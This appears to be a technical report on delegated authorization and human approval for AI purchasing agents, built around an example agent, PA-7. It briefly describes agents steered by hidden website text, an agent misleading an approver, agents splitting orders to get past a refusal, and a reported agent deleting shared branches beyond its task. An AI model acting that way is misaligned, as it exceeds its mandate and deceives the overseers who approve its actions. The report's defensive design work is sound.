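Splitting a budget can still fail when an order goes missing. Suppose PA-7 gives two sub-agents €2,500 each. The first sends a €2,000 order and loses its connection. After ten minutes PA-7 assumes the order has failed, takes back the €2,500 and gives it to a replacement, which spends all of it. The second sub-agent also spends its €2,500. Then the supplier confirms the missing order, which brings the total to €7,000, although PA-7 never had more than €5,000 allocated at once.

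*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses this failure by continuing to count actions whose outcome is uncertain. It also covers chains that merge, such as when two sub-agents ask the same specialist for help. Copying an agent causes a similar problem if each copy gets the full allowance. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore has an agent and its copies share a single allowance.

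For PA-7, it's simpler not to split the budget. The sub-agents can reserve money for each order in the ledger the manufacturer already keeps. Splitting makes more sense for sub-agents that can't always reach the ledger, but it can block orders that the combined budget would cover. For example, a sub-agent with €1,500 left can't place a €1,900 order, even if the other has €2,500 to spare.

### Who makes the narrower token

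Token exchange relies on a central server to issue every narrower token. The server can refuse a request, record who received authority and stop issuing tokens when something goes wrong. But PA-7 can't delegate anything while the server is down, and every new sub-agent requires at least one more request to the server.

In the alternative design, whoever holds a token can narrow it without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a credential that works this way. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. PA-7 could use a macaroon like this:

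1. Supplier B has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with a random identifier and the code s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), and gives it to PA-7.
2. PA-7 adds the condition "quotes only" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "quotes only"). It gives the price-comparison agent the identifier, the condition and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The price-comparison agent can add another condition, such as "until 10:30", and compute s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 10:30").
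4. When the macaroon comes back, Supplier B starts from K and recomputes the codes. If the last one matches, it checks the request against every condition.

The price-comparison agent can't remove "quotes only", because for that it would need s₀. It can only add conditions, so authority can only shrink.

The main drawback is that only a party with K can check a macaroon. Supplier B can check this one because it created it, but the distributor would need K to do so, and anyone with K can also make new macaroons.

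Biscuit, a later token format, uses public-key signatures instead. The token is a list of signed blocks. A holder can add a block with further restrictions, but removing a block invalidates the signature. The distributor needs only the issuer's public key to verify a token, and that key can't be used to forge one. A holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can restrict it further.

When holders narrow their own tokens, the manufacturer may not know which sub-agents exist. PA-7 could pass a narrowed token to twenty sub-agents without leaving a record on a central server. This seems acceptable for quotes, which cost nothing. For orders, the manufacturer would do better to keep the central server, since it has to check the ledger anyway.

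### AIP's test results

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds on Biscuit and adds ways to look up an agent's identity and to send tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. In one example, a coordinating agent starts with $5.00 and permission to use any tool. It gives a research agent $0.50 for searching and browsing, and the research agent gives a temporary helper $0.10 for searching only. Each agent that delegates must state a purpose, and by default a chain can have at most three delegations.

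Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permitted scope | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Checking a token against the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating without stating a purpose | Rejected | Accepted |
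| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

The 600 attempts are closer to six tests, because software that rejects one expired token will almost certainly reject the next 99. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that ordinary signed tokens don't have. AIP's rule about stating a purpose requires only that the field isn't empty, so a misbehaving agent could satisfy it by writing "task".

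The speed results are more useful. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086% of the time. Everything ran on one computer, so the results leave out real network delays, and Prakash didn't compare AIP with an OAuth server. Still, the results suggest that checking a delegation chain is fast enough for almost any agent.

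AIP doesn't solve the shared budget problem. The amount in a token is a limit for that token only, and the service checking it doesn't add up what the agents have spent, so PA-7's two sub-agents could each present a valid AIP token for €5,000. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

Prakash's comparison is also a little unfair to other systems. Prakash claims that macaroons can't express time limits, but Birgisson and colleagues expect almost every macaroon to have one. Prakash also claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, although nested "act" fields can record it if the server includes them.

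### Transaction tokens within one company

An order can pass through several of the manufacturer's own systems before it leaves the company. If one of them changes the quantity from 3 to 300, the next may be unable to detect the change. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an OAuth working group draft, proposes a signed token that fixes the details of one transaction, such as an instruction to buy 100 Microsoft shares. Each system passes the token on unchanged and can compare the instructions it receives with the original.

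These tokens should last for minutes at most, and they work only within one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security policies. Each domain has one service that issues them. A thief who copies a token can still reuse it until it expires, unless the receiving system records which transactions it has already handled. Keeping this record is hard when several copies of the system run without shared memory.

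A system can ask the service for a replacement token. The replacement must not permit more than the original, but the service may let it last longer. An agent could therefore keep its authority past the original expiry time by repeatedly replacing its token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of replacements if the service allows them to last longer. A stricter standard for agents could forbid any token from lasting longer than the authority it came from.

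### Crossing to another company

Supplier B can't accept the manufacturer's transaction token, which is invalid outside the manufacturer's own domain. Supplier B also has no reason to trust the service that signed it. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, propose a way to convert one company's authority into another's:

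1. The price-comparison agent presents its transaction token to the manufacturer's authorization server and asks for access to Supplier B.
2. The manufacturer's server checks the token, removes internal details and replaces the buyer's internal ID with one that Supplier B recognizes. It then signs a grant, which works only once and should last no more than five minutes, preferably one or less.
3. The agent takes the grant to Supplier B's authorization server.
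4. That server checks the signature and issues its own access token, which Supplier B's sales agent can accept.

The grant can't permit more than the transaction token did. But the two companies must first have a trust agreement that covers matters such as how to translate IDs. The manufacturer can arrange this with its approved suppliers, much as it can exchange keys with them. If Supplier B then contacts the distributor, the next crossing depends on a separate agreement between those two. The manufacturer has no say in that agreement, and the transaction's original ID may be lost in the crossing.

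The grant also leaves out the path the request took inside the manufacturer. That protects the manufacturer's privacy, but Supplier B can't see that PA-7 gave the search to another agent. If the price-comparison agent misbehaves, the manufacturer's records may be the only ones that show who delegated to it.

Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, says a company should be able to check authority from another company without an agreement made for that purpose and without contacting the other company during each request. Contacting the other company takes time, fails if its server is down and reveals where its agents are working. The draft lists requirements for this but doesn't propose a solution.

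Some of the difficulty at first contact will remain under any solution, because an impostor can publish a key too. Reece separates obtaining a key from knowing which real company it belongs to, and argues that technology can fully solve only the first problem. But the shop has to accept a key without full proof of its owner only once, because the manufacturer can sign each new key with the old one, which lets the shop follow the changes.

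Specialists disagree about how much new work this requires. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* argues that the necessary standards mostly exist and that developers need to combine them. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism meets all the cross-company requirements. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, also lists the use of transaction tokens between companies as a gap, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

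None of these methods controls an agent that can get access another way. If PA-7 still has the buyer's password for Supplier B's website, it can log in as the buyer instead of using its narrowed token.

### Telling suppliers that authority has ended

Suppose that at 10:00 the head of procurement learns that an attacker is steering PA-7 through hidden text on a website, and withdraws its authority. Every supplier that might accept PA-7's tokens now has to find out that its authority has been withdrawn.

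The simplest way to withdraw authority is to let the tokens expire. The authorization server must also stop renewing them and cancel any refresh token. If each supplier runs its own authorization server, the manufacturer may have to contact forty servers.

A status list can be faster. The issuer publishes a signed list of unexpired tokens that are no longer valid. Suppliers download it at intervals and check each order against their own copy, without contacting the manufacturer. Legant, a small open-source project, works roughly like this. A supplier that downloads the list every minute could still accept PA-7's tokens for about a minute after the list changes.

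The supplier also needs a rule for when it can't get a new list. Legant's default is to keep accepting tokens until they expire. This keeps orders moving during an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can block the download use a withdrawn token until it expires. Reece would have suppliers set a maximum age for the list and fail safe once the list exceeds it. For orders that spend money, refusing the tokens seems the better default.

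With shared security signals, the manufacturer instead sends suppliers a message when something changes. Lombardo recommends the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework and its standard messages about user sessions and accounts. A newer draft called WISE, which Lombardo co-wrote, extends these messages to software, including agents. Messages can arrive late or not at all, so suppliers still need one of the other methods as a backup. Ardur, another small project, combines short lifetimes, status lists and shared signals.

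Macaroons, as Birgisson and colleagues designed them, can also require fresh proof from another service. PA-7's macaroon could require a recent confirmation from the manufacturer that the mandate is still valid. Once the manufacturer stopped giving confirmations, the macaroon would be useless everywhere, including for sub-agents. But PA-7 would again depend on the manufacturer's server being available.

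### Withdrawing authority from sub-agents

Cancelling PA-7's token may have no effect on the price-comparison agent. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. Some servers cancel the new token when the old one is cancelled, but the standard doesn't require it.

Delays can also add up along the chain. Suppose each token lasts five minutes and the servers check only whether the incoming token has expired. PA-7 could exchange its cancelled token in the last second, the next agent could do the same, and a third token could remain valid until almost 10:15. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow, but don't require, their token service to check whether an incoming access token has been cancelled. If no token could expire later than its parent token, all of them would expire by 10:05.

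*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes an existing design in which each sub-agent regularly needs proof that its parent is still active. If PA-7 stops providing proof, its sub-agents and any agents below them lose their authority within a known time. The drawback is that an ordinary crash of PA-7 could also stop them all.

Stopping everything below PA-7 can also be excessive, because the manufacturer's purchasing agents share the price-comparison agent. If PA-8, which buys machinery, has also delegated to that agent, it should keep working for PA-8. *VERA* (2026) therefore withdraws individual links in the chain instead of whole agents. UCAN, a system for passing signed permissions between programs, similarly lets any earlier delegator withdraw its part of the chain by sending a signed message.

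*VERA* requires software to calculate the effect of simultaneous withdrawals together. If the manufacturer cancels only PA-7's link or only PA-8's, the price-comparison agent keeps running because of the other link. Software that works out the two cases separately and combines the results would therefore leave the agent running after the manufacturer had cancelled both.

The agent should not keep all its permissions just because it stays active. If PA-7 was the only source of its permission to request quotes for spare parts, it should lose that permission but continue requesting quotes for machinery.

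### Orders already under way

At 10:00, PA-7 might have one order waiting in a queue, another that Supplier B has accepted but not shipped, and a third in a delivery van. Cancelling a token doesn't recall any of them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to certify that no message or task still in progress can get anything else accepted under the withdrawn authority. That would cover the order in the queue. Supplier B has already accepted the other two, so the manufacturer has to ask for a cancellation or return the goods.

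*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out a procedure for withdrawing authority from an agent that has other agents below it. The control system marks every agent below the withdrawn one as invalid and notifies the software running them. That software stops new work, cancels or contains whatever it can, and reports any agents it can't reach. The operator records what finished before the withdrawal and what remains at risk. If the process takes longer than a preset limit, a person takes over.

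API Evangelist (2026) recommends measuring the whole process by Revocation Completion Time, the time from the decision to withdraw authority until the last covered route has confirmed that it can no longer use that authority. If the manufacturer decides to cancel PA-7 at 10:00, its database might mark PA-7 as cancelled within a second, while a sub-agent's token keeps working at Supplier B until 10:05 and a background job sends an order at 10:20. The completion time would be at least 20 minutes. The figure is of little use unless the manufacturer also lists the routes it checked.

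### How long tokens should last

Suppose the attacker has PA-7 place a €2,000 order every two minutes. Suppliers check its tokens offline, so they look at the signature and expiry time but don't ask whether the token is still valid. Nobody checks the budget during the order, so the €20,000 monthly limit doesn't stop the purchases. In the worst case, the manufacturer withdraws PA-7's authority just after PA-7 receives a new token, and PA-7 places an order right away. The table shows how much PA-7 could still spend and how often it would have to renew its token in normal use.

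| Token lifetime | Orders after withdrawal | Value | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Up to 30 | €60,000 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | Up to 8 | €16,000 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | Up to 3 | €6,000 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 1 | €2,000 | 1,440 |

Shortening the token lifetime from 60 minutes to five reduces the possible loss by €54,000 and adds a modest server load. A company with 10,000 agents would process about 33 renewals a second instead of about three.

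Outages are a bigger concern. If the authorization server fails for 20 minutes, agents with five-minute tokens all stop within five minutes. Agents that renew 60-minute tokens halfway through have at least 30 minutes left when the server fails, so none of them stops. For an agent that orders spare parts, a 20-minute pause is usually harmless, and five-minute tokens are clearly worth it. A hospital whose agent orders urgent supplies might choose longer-lived tokens, or keep a manual way to order during outages.

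Short lifetimes also protect less against a faster agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) shows that possible damage grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. If PA-7 placed an order every ten seconds, even a five-minute token would allow 30 orders worth €60,000. The paper proposes limiting the number of actions instead. A token good for three orders allows at most €6,000 of spending at any speed. But someone has to count the orders, and suppliers that work offline can count only their own. If the token worked at forty suppliers, PA-7 could place three orders with each and spend €240,000. Each token should therefore work at only one supplier, and the server should limit how many tokens it issues at a time.

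PA-7's tokens don't all need the same lifetime. A token that only allows quote requests could reasonably last an hour, since misuse might reveal prices but can't spend money. For orders, the manufacturer already needs a live check of the ledger, and the gateway can check at the same time whether the mandate is still valid. If suppliers accept only orders that the gateway has signed, PA-7 can't place new orders once the withdrawal reaches the gateway. The manufacturer then accepts that an outage of the gateway or the ledger will stop all purchasing until somebody fixes it.

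## Obtaining an approval that counts as authorization

PA-7's mandate allows an order above €2,000 if a manager with approval rights agrees. Suppose PA-7 is preparing a €7,500 order for bearings from Supplier B. Its software opens a window that reads "Order bearings from Supplier B?", somebody clicks "allow", and PA-7 sends the order with a note that it has approval.

This is only a local confirmation. The agent's own software writes the question, displays it and records the answer, and it can get any of these wrong. PA-7 may have misread the quote and shown €750. Hidden text on a website may have led it to describe the purchase as routine. A bug may record a closed window as a yes. Supplier B receives the same message in every case. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, notes that "human approval" in current agent systems is often only a question of this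 kind.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a model they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Under their draft, a confirmation in the agent's interface isn't authorization by itself. It must be backed by a verifiable grant from the authorization server, which the agent should obtain before it uses the protected service.

The rule depends on how the server receives the decision. If PA-7 reports that somebody clicked "allow" and the server issues a token on that basis, a false report results in a valid token, which gives Supplier B more reason to believe the report. The server has to get the decision directly from the person, through a channel that PA-7 doesn't control.

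### CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a finished OpenID Foundation standard from 2021. It wasn't designed for AI agents. In Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, the examples include a bank teller confirming a customer's identity and a shopper using a phone to authorize a payment at a till. The client asks the authorization server to contact a user on another device, usually a phone. With PA-7 as the client, the messages would be:

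1. PA-7 sends the manufacturer's authorization server a request that lists the permissions it wants. The request includes one hint about whom to ask, such as the manager's email address. PA-7 can add a short "binding message", such as W4SCT.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns an ID for it and an expiry time.
3. The server contacts the manager's phone. The manager logs in and agrees or refuses.
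4. PA-7 gets the result in the way it registered for. In poll mode it keeps asking, in ping mode the server tells it when the result is ready, and in push mode the server sends the result directly.
5. If the manager agreed, PA-7 now has an access token and can send it to Supplier B with the order.

PA-7 can't produce this token by itself, which makes CIBA much better than a local confirmation. But PA-7 still chooses whom to ask. Although the server must check that the hint matches a valid user, CIBA doesn't require it to check that this user is authorized to approve a €7,500 order.

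PA-7 also writes the description. The binding message is meant to help a user match the prompt on the phone to the transaction on another screen. A random code such as W4SCT is enough for that, but the manager can't learn anything about the bearings from it. An extension could add the order details, and PA-7 could sign its request, but the signature would prove only that PA-7 wrote those details.

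CIBA specifies little about what the manager should see. In a 2025 mailing-list thread, *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, Hardt objected that CIBA doesn't address how to obtain consent. Another participant replied that CIBA has a section with nearly that title. That section requires the server to obtain a decision but mostly lets the server choose how.

Kasselman and colleagues point out that CIBA doesn't suit confirmations in the middle of a task, because only the client can start a request. PA-7 has to recognize that it needs approval before it can ask, but sometimes only Supplier B has the information that shows this, for example when delivery charges push the final price over a limit. Lombardo describes the alternative as letting the protected service start the process. Four people then proposed such a mechanism. Three of them had co-written the AIMS draft, and one of those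 three, Brian Campbell, had also co-written CIBA.

### The Transaction Authorization Challenge

In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the relying service asks for the approval. It sends a challenge, which is a signed description of one operation, and waits for a token that covers that operation. The agent only carries messages. A separate program, called the client in the draft, deals with the authorization server. In the example, the client is the manufacturer's procurement app.

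Some arrangements have to exist already. The manufacturer has told Supplier B about the €2,000 limit, and its gateway lets larger orders through only to suppliers that issue challenges. Supplier B trusts the manufacturer's authorization server to handle approvals, and that server recognizes Supplier B's signature. The €7,500 order then goes as follows:

1. PA-7 sends the order with its ordinary token and a header indicating that it can handle challenges.
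2. Supplier B refuses the order with the error "transaction_authorization_required" and attaches a signed challenge.
3. PA-7 passes the challenge to the procurement app without changing it.
4. The app checks the signature, the expiry time and which server the challenge is for. It can show the order to the buyer, who may decide to stop here. Otherwise it submits the challenge to the manufacturer's authorization server.
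5. The server makes its own checks, works out who must approve the order and gives the app an ID for the pending request.
6. The server shows the order to the manager. The app asks for the result at intervals, normally of at least five seconds, and the server answers "authorization_pending".
7. The manager agrees. The next time the app asks, the server returns an access token for this order.
8. The app gives the token to PA-7, which sends the order again with the new token.
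9. Supplier B checks that the token comes from the right server, is meant for Supplier B, hasn't expired, and matches both the challenge and the order. It then accepts the order.

The challenge in step 2 might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://orders.supplier-b.example",
  "aud": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "iat": 1804582800,
  "exp": 1804583100,
  "jti": "challenge-5519",
  "txn": "order-88213",
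  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "spare-parts-order",
    "actions": ["place_order"],
    "items": [{ "part": "bearing 22216", "quantity": 30 }],
    "total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "7500.00" },
    "includes": ["tax", "delivery"],
    "deliver_to": "Plant 2, goods entrance",
    "repair_job": "M-3307"
  }],
  "reason": "Orders above EUR 2,000 need the customer's approval.",
  "act": { "sub": "PA-7" }
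}
```

Supplier B is the issuer ("iss"), and the manufacturer's server is the intended recipient ("aud"). The "txn" field identifies the transaction, and the token must contain the same value. The "act" field names the agent that tried to place the order, so PA-8 can't use an approval meant for PA-7. The challenge expires after five minutes, but the manager can take longer, because the server sets a separate time limit once it accepts the challenge.

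The server may issue a token for less than the challenge describes, but never for more. If the manager approves only 20 bearings, Supplier B must refuse an order for 30. The token should expire quickly (after two minutes in the draft's example). The supplier should accept a token for a purchase only once.

Supplier B can also use the transaction ID to recognize a duplicate order after a lost connection. The draft covers how to detect the duplicate, but a purchasing standard would also have to specify the supplier's reply, which should be the result of the first order.

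The table compares what each method leaves in the agent's hands.

| | Local confirmation | CIBA | Transaction Authorization Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for approval | The agent | The agent, as client | The supplier |
| Who describes the order | The agent | Mostly the agent | The supplier, in a signed challenge |
| Who chooses the approver | Whoever is at the screen decides | The agent, with a hint | The authorization server |
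| What the supplier can check | Nothing | A token with certain permissions | A token for this order |

### Status of the proposal

The challenge is an individual Internet-Draft. As of early December 2026, it still appears to be at its first numbered version, which dates from June and expires on 27 December. The OAuth working group doesn't appear to have adopted it. An earlier text from May, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), proposed a special transaction token. The June version uses an ordinary access token, so services can reuse their existing checks.

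The IETF (2026) lists slides on the proposal for the working group's meeting on 23 July, but the group has a heavy workload. Minutes from 1 June (IETF, 2026) record 32 incoming drafts on agents and a warning that the group could be overrun. One participant asked how many of the drafts had been deployed and how many were AI-generated. By August, DeCock cited a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the group on all subjects.

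Some of those drafts overlap with this one. Zehavi would let a service that refuses a request return the authorization details it needs, which the client can then use in a new OAuth request. In a May mailing-list exchange with Lombardo (2026), Judith Kahrer proposed that an authorization server could ask a client for more information, for instance to check that an agent still has the user's mandate. Lombardo had led a similar effort and reported two difficulties. Services might send many kinds of challenge, and the challenge had to go in a header, where space is limited, because putting it in the body of the reply would break protocols such as MCP.

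Rosomakho and colleagues also put their challenge in a header. An order for 30 identical bearings fits there, but an order for 200 different parts may not. For the larger order, the challenge could refer to an order stored at Supplier B. Supplier B might change the stored order after the manager approves it, but including a hash of the order in the challenge would reveal any change.

### What the approver sees

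Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the server from relying on PA-7's description of the order. What the manager sees should come from the signed challenge, the supplier's record of the order, or other information that the server can authenticate and link to the challenge. They require the operation to be "sufficiently described" but leave the details to each application.

For this purchase, the manager should see at least:

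- the supplier, the parts and the quantity
- the total with tax and delivery, and the delivery address
- the agent, the buyer it is acting for and the repair job
- the limit that the order exceeds

Banks have faced a similar problem with payments. OneSpan's *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way* describes a principle called "What You See Is What You Sign" and notes that showing the user a hash or a session number isn't enough. A CIBA prompt that shows only the code W4SCT would fail that standard.

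Supplier B signs the challenge and the manufacturer's server issues the token, so the manager signs nothing. Supplier B has to trust that the server issued the token only after someone entitled to approve the order did so. That is probably enough for Supplier B, since the manufacturer can hardly disown a token from its own server. The manufacturer's auditor needs more, because the draft doesn't require the token to name the approver. The server therefore has to record who decided, when, and what was on the screen.

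### Who may approve

The draft leaves the choice of approver to the authorization server's policy. The approver can be the user, another resource owner, an administrator or a company's approval process. The manufacturer therefore needs a list of who may approve what. For example, an entry might let the plant manager approve spare parts up to €10,000 until 30 June. A court or auditor may later want to know what the list contained on a given day.

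The server should check the list again when the manager answers, because the manager may have changed jobs since the request went out. It should also reject the buyer as an approver, even if the buyer is on the list, so that no one can both start and approve the same purchase.

The manager has to log in to the server in a way that PA-7 can't imitate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend passkeys or other phishing-resistant methods for users who delegate authority, and the same methods make sense for approvals. The passkey should be on a device that no agent operates.

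Being on the list doesn't let the manager change the rest of the mandate. If PA-7 has already spent €14,000 this month, this order would bring the total to €21,500, over the monthly limit, which the manager can't lift. The server should then refuse the request without asking anyone. If enough of the limit remains, the server should reserve €7,500 in the ledger while it waits for approval.

This is harder for a shop that has never dealt with the manufacturer. The shop has to choose an authorization server it trusts to handle the approval. Its own server won't be able to identify the manufacturer's managers, and to use the manufacturer's server, the shop needs some reason to believe that the server belongs to the manufacturer.

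### When the order changes

The manager agreed to buy 30 bearings from Supplier B for €7,500. If PA-7 could use that approval for a €9,500 order, or for an order from Supplier C, the manager would have approved buying bearings without controlling the price or the supplier. An attacker could wait for the manager to approve a reasonable request and then change it.

European payment law has a rule against this. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers "dynamic linking" in strong customer authentication. Where it applies, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code.

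The challenge works similarly. The token is valid only at Supplier B, for one transaction ID and one set of details. If PA-7 turns to Supplier C, Supplier C has to issue a new challenge and the manager has to decide again.

For a purchase of goods, the items and the delivery address need the same protection as the amount and the payee, so the challenge above includes them. Otherwise, someone could replace the bearings with €7,500 worth of laptops, or have the order delivered to a rented warehouse, without changing the amount or the payee.

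Strict rules of this kind can be inconvenient. EBA's *Dynamic linking* contains a question that the European Banking Federation sent to the European Banking Authority in 2020 about card purchases whose final amount differs from the one the customer authenticated. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, objected that asking customers to authenticate again annoys them and loses merchants sales, and suggested allowing some difference between the two amounts.

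A tolerance seems reasonable if the approver can see it. Supplier B could write "up to €7,650" in its challenge to allow for delivery charges, and the manager would then knowingly approve €7,650. Supplier B has to include the margin from the start, because the server can't add it later. A hidden 2% tolerance would be worse, since dishonest suppliers would soon learn to charge 2% more.

### Two approvers, refusals and absences

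Suppose the manufacturer requires two managers to approve any order above €5,000. The draft doesn't define a two-person rule, but it allows for company approval processes and lets the server issue a token only after it has every required approval. The server would show both managers the same challenge and check that they are different people. If the order changed after the first manager approved it, both would have to start again.

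CIBA handles this less well because each request identifies one user. PA-7 would have to send two requests and combine the answers, so the untrusted program would be determining whether enough people had approved. The server could do this instead, but the company would have to design that part itself.

If a manager refuses, the server returns "access_denied" and issues no token. That code alone doesn't show whether the manager objected to the price, the supplier or the whole purchase. PA-7 might respond by splitting the order into smaller ones, so the gateway should block further orders for repair job M-3307 until a person reopens the job. It also helps if the manager can give a reason PA-7 can use, such as "get a second quote".

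If the manager doesn't answer before the request expires, it isn't approved. The server returns "expired_token", and PA-7 has to start again with a new challenge. Pending requests last five minutes in the draft's examples, which is too short for someone in a meeting. Four hours might suit spare parts, if Supplier B holds the price that long and the mandate doesn't end first. The final token can still expire after two minutes, because the server issues it only after the manager has decided.

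For longer absences, the manufacturer should name deputies in advance, with their own limits and dates. The server can then pass the request to a deputy after, say, an hour. PA-7 shouldn't choose the deputy, because it might learn to pick the manager who agrees to everything. An absent manager shouldn't lend anyone a login, because the record would then name the wrong approver. If nobody entitled to approve is available, PA-7 can't place the order. For urgent repairs, the manufacturer could keep a telephone procedure that doesn't involve the agent.

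### Approving a whole plan in advance

Some jobs need several large orders. Suppose overhauling a conveyor requires €7,500 of bearings from Supplier B, a €4,000 belt from Supplier C and a €5,200 motor from Supplier D. The manager may prefer to review the whole €16,700 plan once, and would probably make a better decision that way than by reviewing three separate requests over two weeks.

One approval token can't cover the plan, because each token is valid for a single operation. But the draft lets the server approve a challenge without further interaction, so the manager could approve the plan on the server before PA-7 starts. Each supplier would still issue a challenge, and the server would compare it with the plan. If the two matched, the server would issue a token immediately and mark that item as bought. If Supplier C ran out of belts and PA-7 tried another supplier, the server would ask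 the manager for approval.

CIBA could also be useful here, because the manager approves the plan before the task begins. The server would still need a reliable copy of the plan to show the manager.

The plan has to be specific. "Buy whatever the conveyor needs" is closer to a new mandate than to an approval. In payment law, the EBA refers to a rule that authentication for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the particular payees. The plan should likewise have a total and a list of suppliers, plus a maximum price for each item and an end date. The question the EBA was answering raised the problem of batches with thousands of account numbers. Similarly, a plan with hundreds of parts would be just as precise, but a manager would find it almost impossible to review.

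Advance approval can also let through orders that are no longer needed, a risk that approving each order separately avoids. If the factory decides in the second week to scrap the conveyor, the motor still matches the plan, and the server will approve the order without human review. The maintenance department could prevent this by closing the repair job, as long as the server checks that the job is open before it issues each token.

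### True information and bad decisions

The manager can still approve a bad purchase even if all of these checks succeed. The screen might truthfully show 30 bearings for €7,500 but leave out that the factory already has 40 in stock, or that another approved supplier charges €4,000. Supplier B writes the description and the stated reason for the request, and it profits if the manager agrees, so it has no reason to mention either fact. The signature stops PA-7 from altering the description, but it doesn't make the description impartial.

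The manufacturer's server could add facts from the company's own records, such as the stock level and the last price paid. But someone has to decide which facts matter for which purchases, and it's impossible to list them all in advance. If the server adds everything, a manager with twenty lines to read may overlook the one about the stock.

The manager can also be misled before the prompt appears. An attacker who controls PA-7 could have it tell the manager that the production line has stopped and an approval request is on its way. The request is genuine, with a valid signature and a correct price, but the manager approves it because of a false story that wasn't in the challenge. Rosomakho and colleagues require the client to treat the agent's descriptions as advisory, but they can't make the manager do the same.

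CIBA has an optional defense against unexpected prompts. The user has a secret code, and the client must ask for it each time before the server will send a prompt. This works for a customer standing at a bank counter, but it doesn't suit a manager who isn't dealing with PA-7. Someone who believes the line has stopped would also probably give PA-7 the code anyway. For an order of this size, the manager could phone the maintenance department, using a number from the company directory rather than from PA-7's message, and ask whether the conveyor is broken.

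## Choosing which actions need approval

A manager can phone the maintenance department about one €7,500 order, but not about everything the manufacturer's agents do. PA-7's mandate requires approval only for orders over €2,000. Some cheaper actions could do real harm without needing approval, and €2,000 may be the wrong threshold.

### What makes an action worth asking about

The price of an order is only a rough guide to the possible loss. If PA-7 buys €1,900 of bearings that don't fit and the supplier takes them back for a 10% fee, the manufacturer loses €190 and some time. If a mechanic installs a bearing that is too weak, a production line may stop for a day. A price limit is still useful because a gateway can check it without assessing the purchase, but the head of procurement should choose the figure with the likely loss in mind.

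Reversibility matters for the same reason. The manufacturer can cancel an order that hasn't shipped, but it can't take back a confidential drawing that PA-7 has emailed to a supplier. Irreversible actions appear to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and an AI model judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, 300 actions a day would include two or three. The share could be higher in purchasing, because nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

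Some losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If PA-7 forwards Supplier B's confidential quote to a competitor, Supplier B is harmed, so the manufacturer should consider more than its own losses when deciding whether that action needs approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets an automated check review all of his own coding but reviews by hand when the work touches other teams.

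There is reason to require approval for a new kind of action, because nobody yet knows how often the agent gets it wrong. Examples are a first order from a supplier, a new delivery address or ten times the usual quantity. The need for approval fades as the agent builds a record, but past approvals are weak evidence that the record is good. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A gateway that relaxed its rules after 50 approvals might be relying on a tired manager who hadn't checked the orders. It would do better to count orders that arrived and fitted.

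The last criterion is whether an action departs from the mandate. An order that breaks a limit no manager may lift never needs a decision. The harder case is an action that stays within every limit but goes beyond the task, which practitioners in the same study had also seen. For example, PA-7 might be asked for one bearing and add a €300 maintenance kit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server as well. In response, Anthropic built an automated check that treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, the maintenance kit would need approval, although it costs much less than €2,000.

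### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agents together take 300 actions a day, counting every quote request, basket and order. A manager who reviews each one for 20 seconds spends 100 minutes a day on reviews. If the manager reviews only the six orders above €2,000, for three minutes each, the work takes 18 minutes and each large order gets nine times as much attention.

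Twenty seconds is a fair guess for a quick review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary approval prompt and 33 seconds with one that brought together the relevant history. At 33 seconds each, 300 reviews would take 165 minutes.

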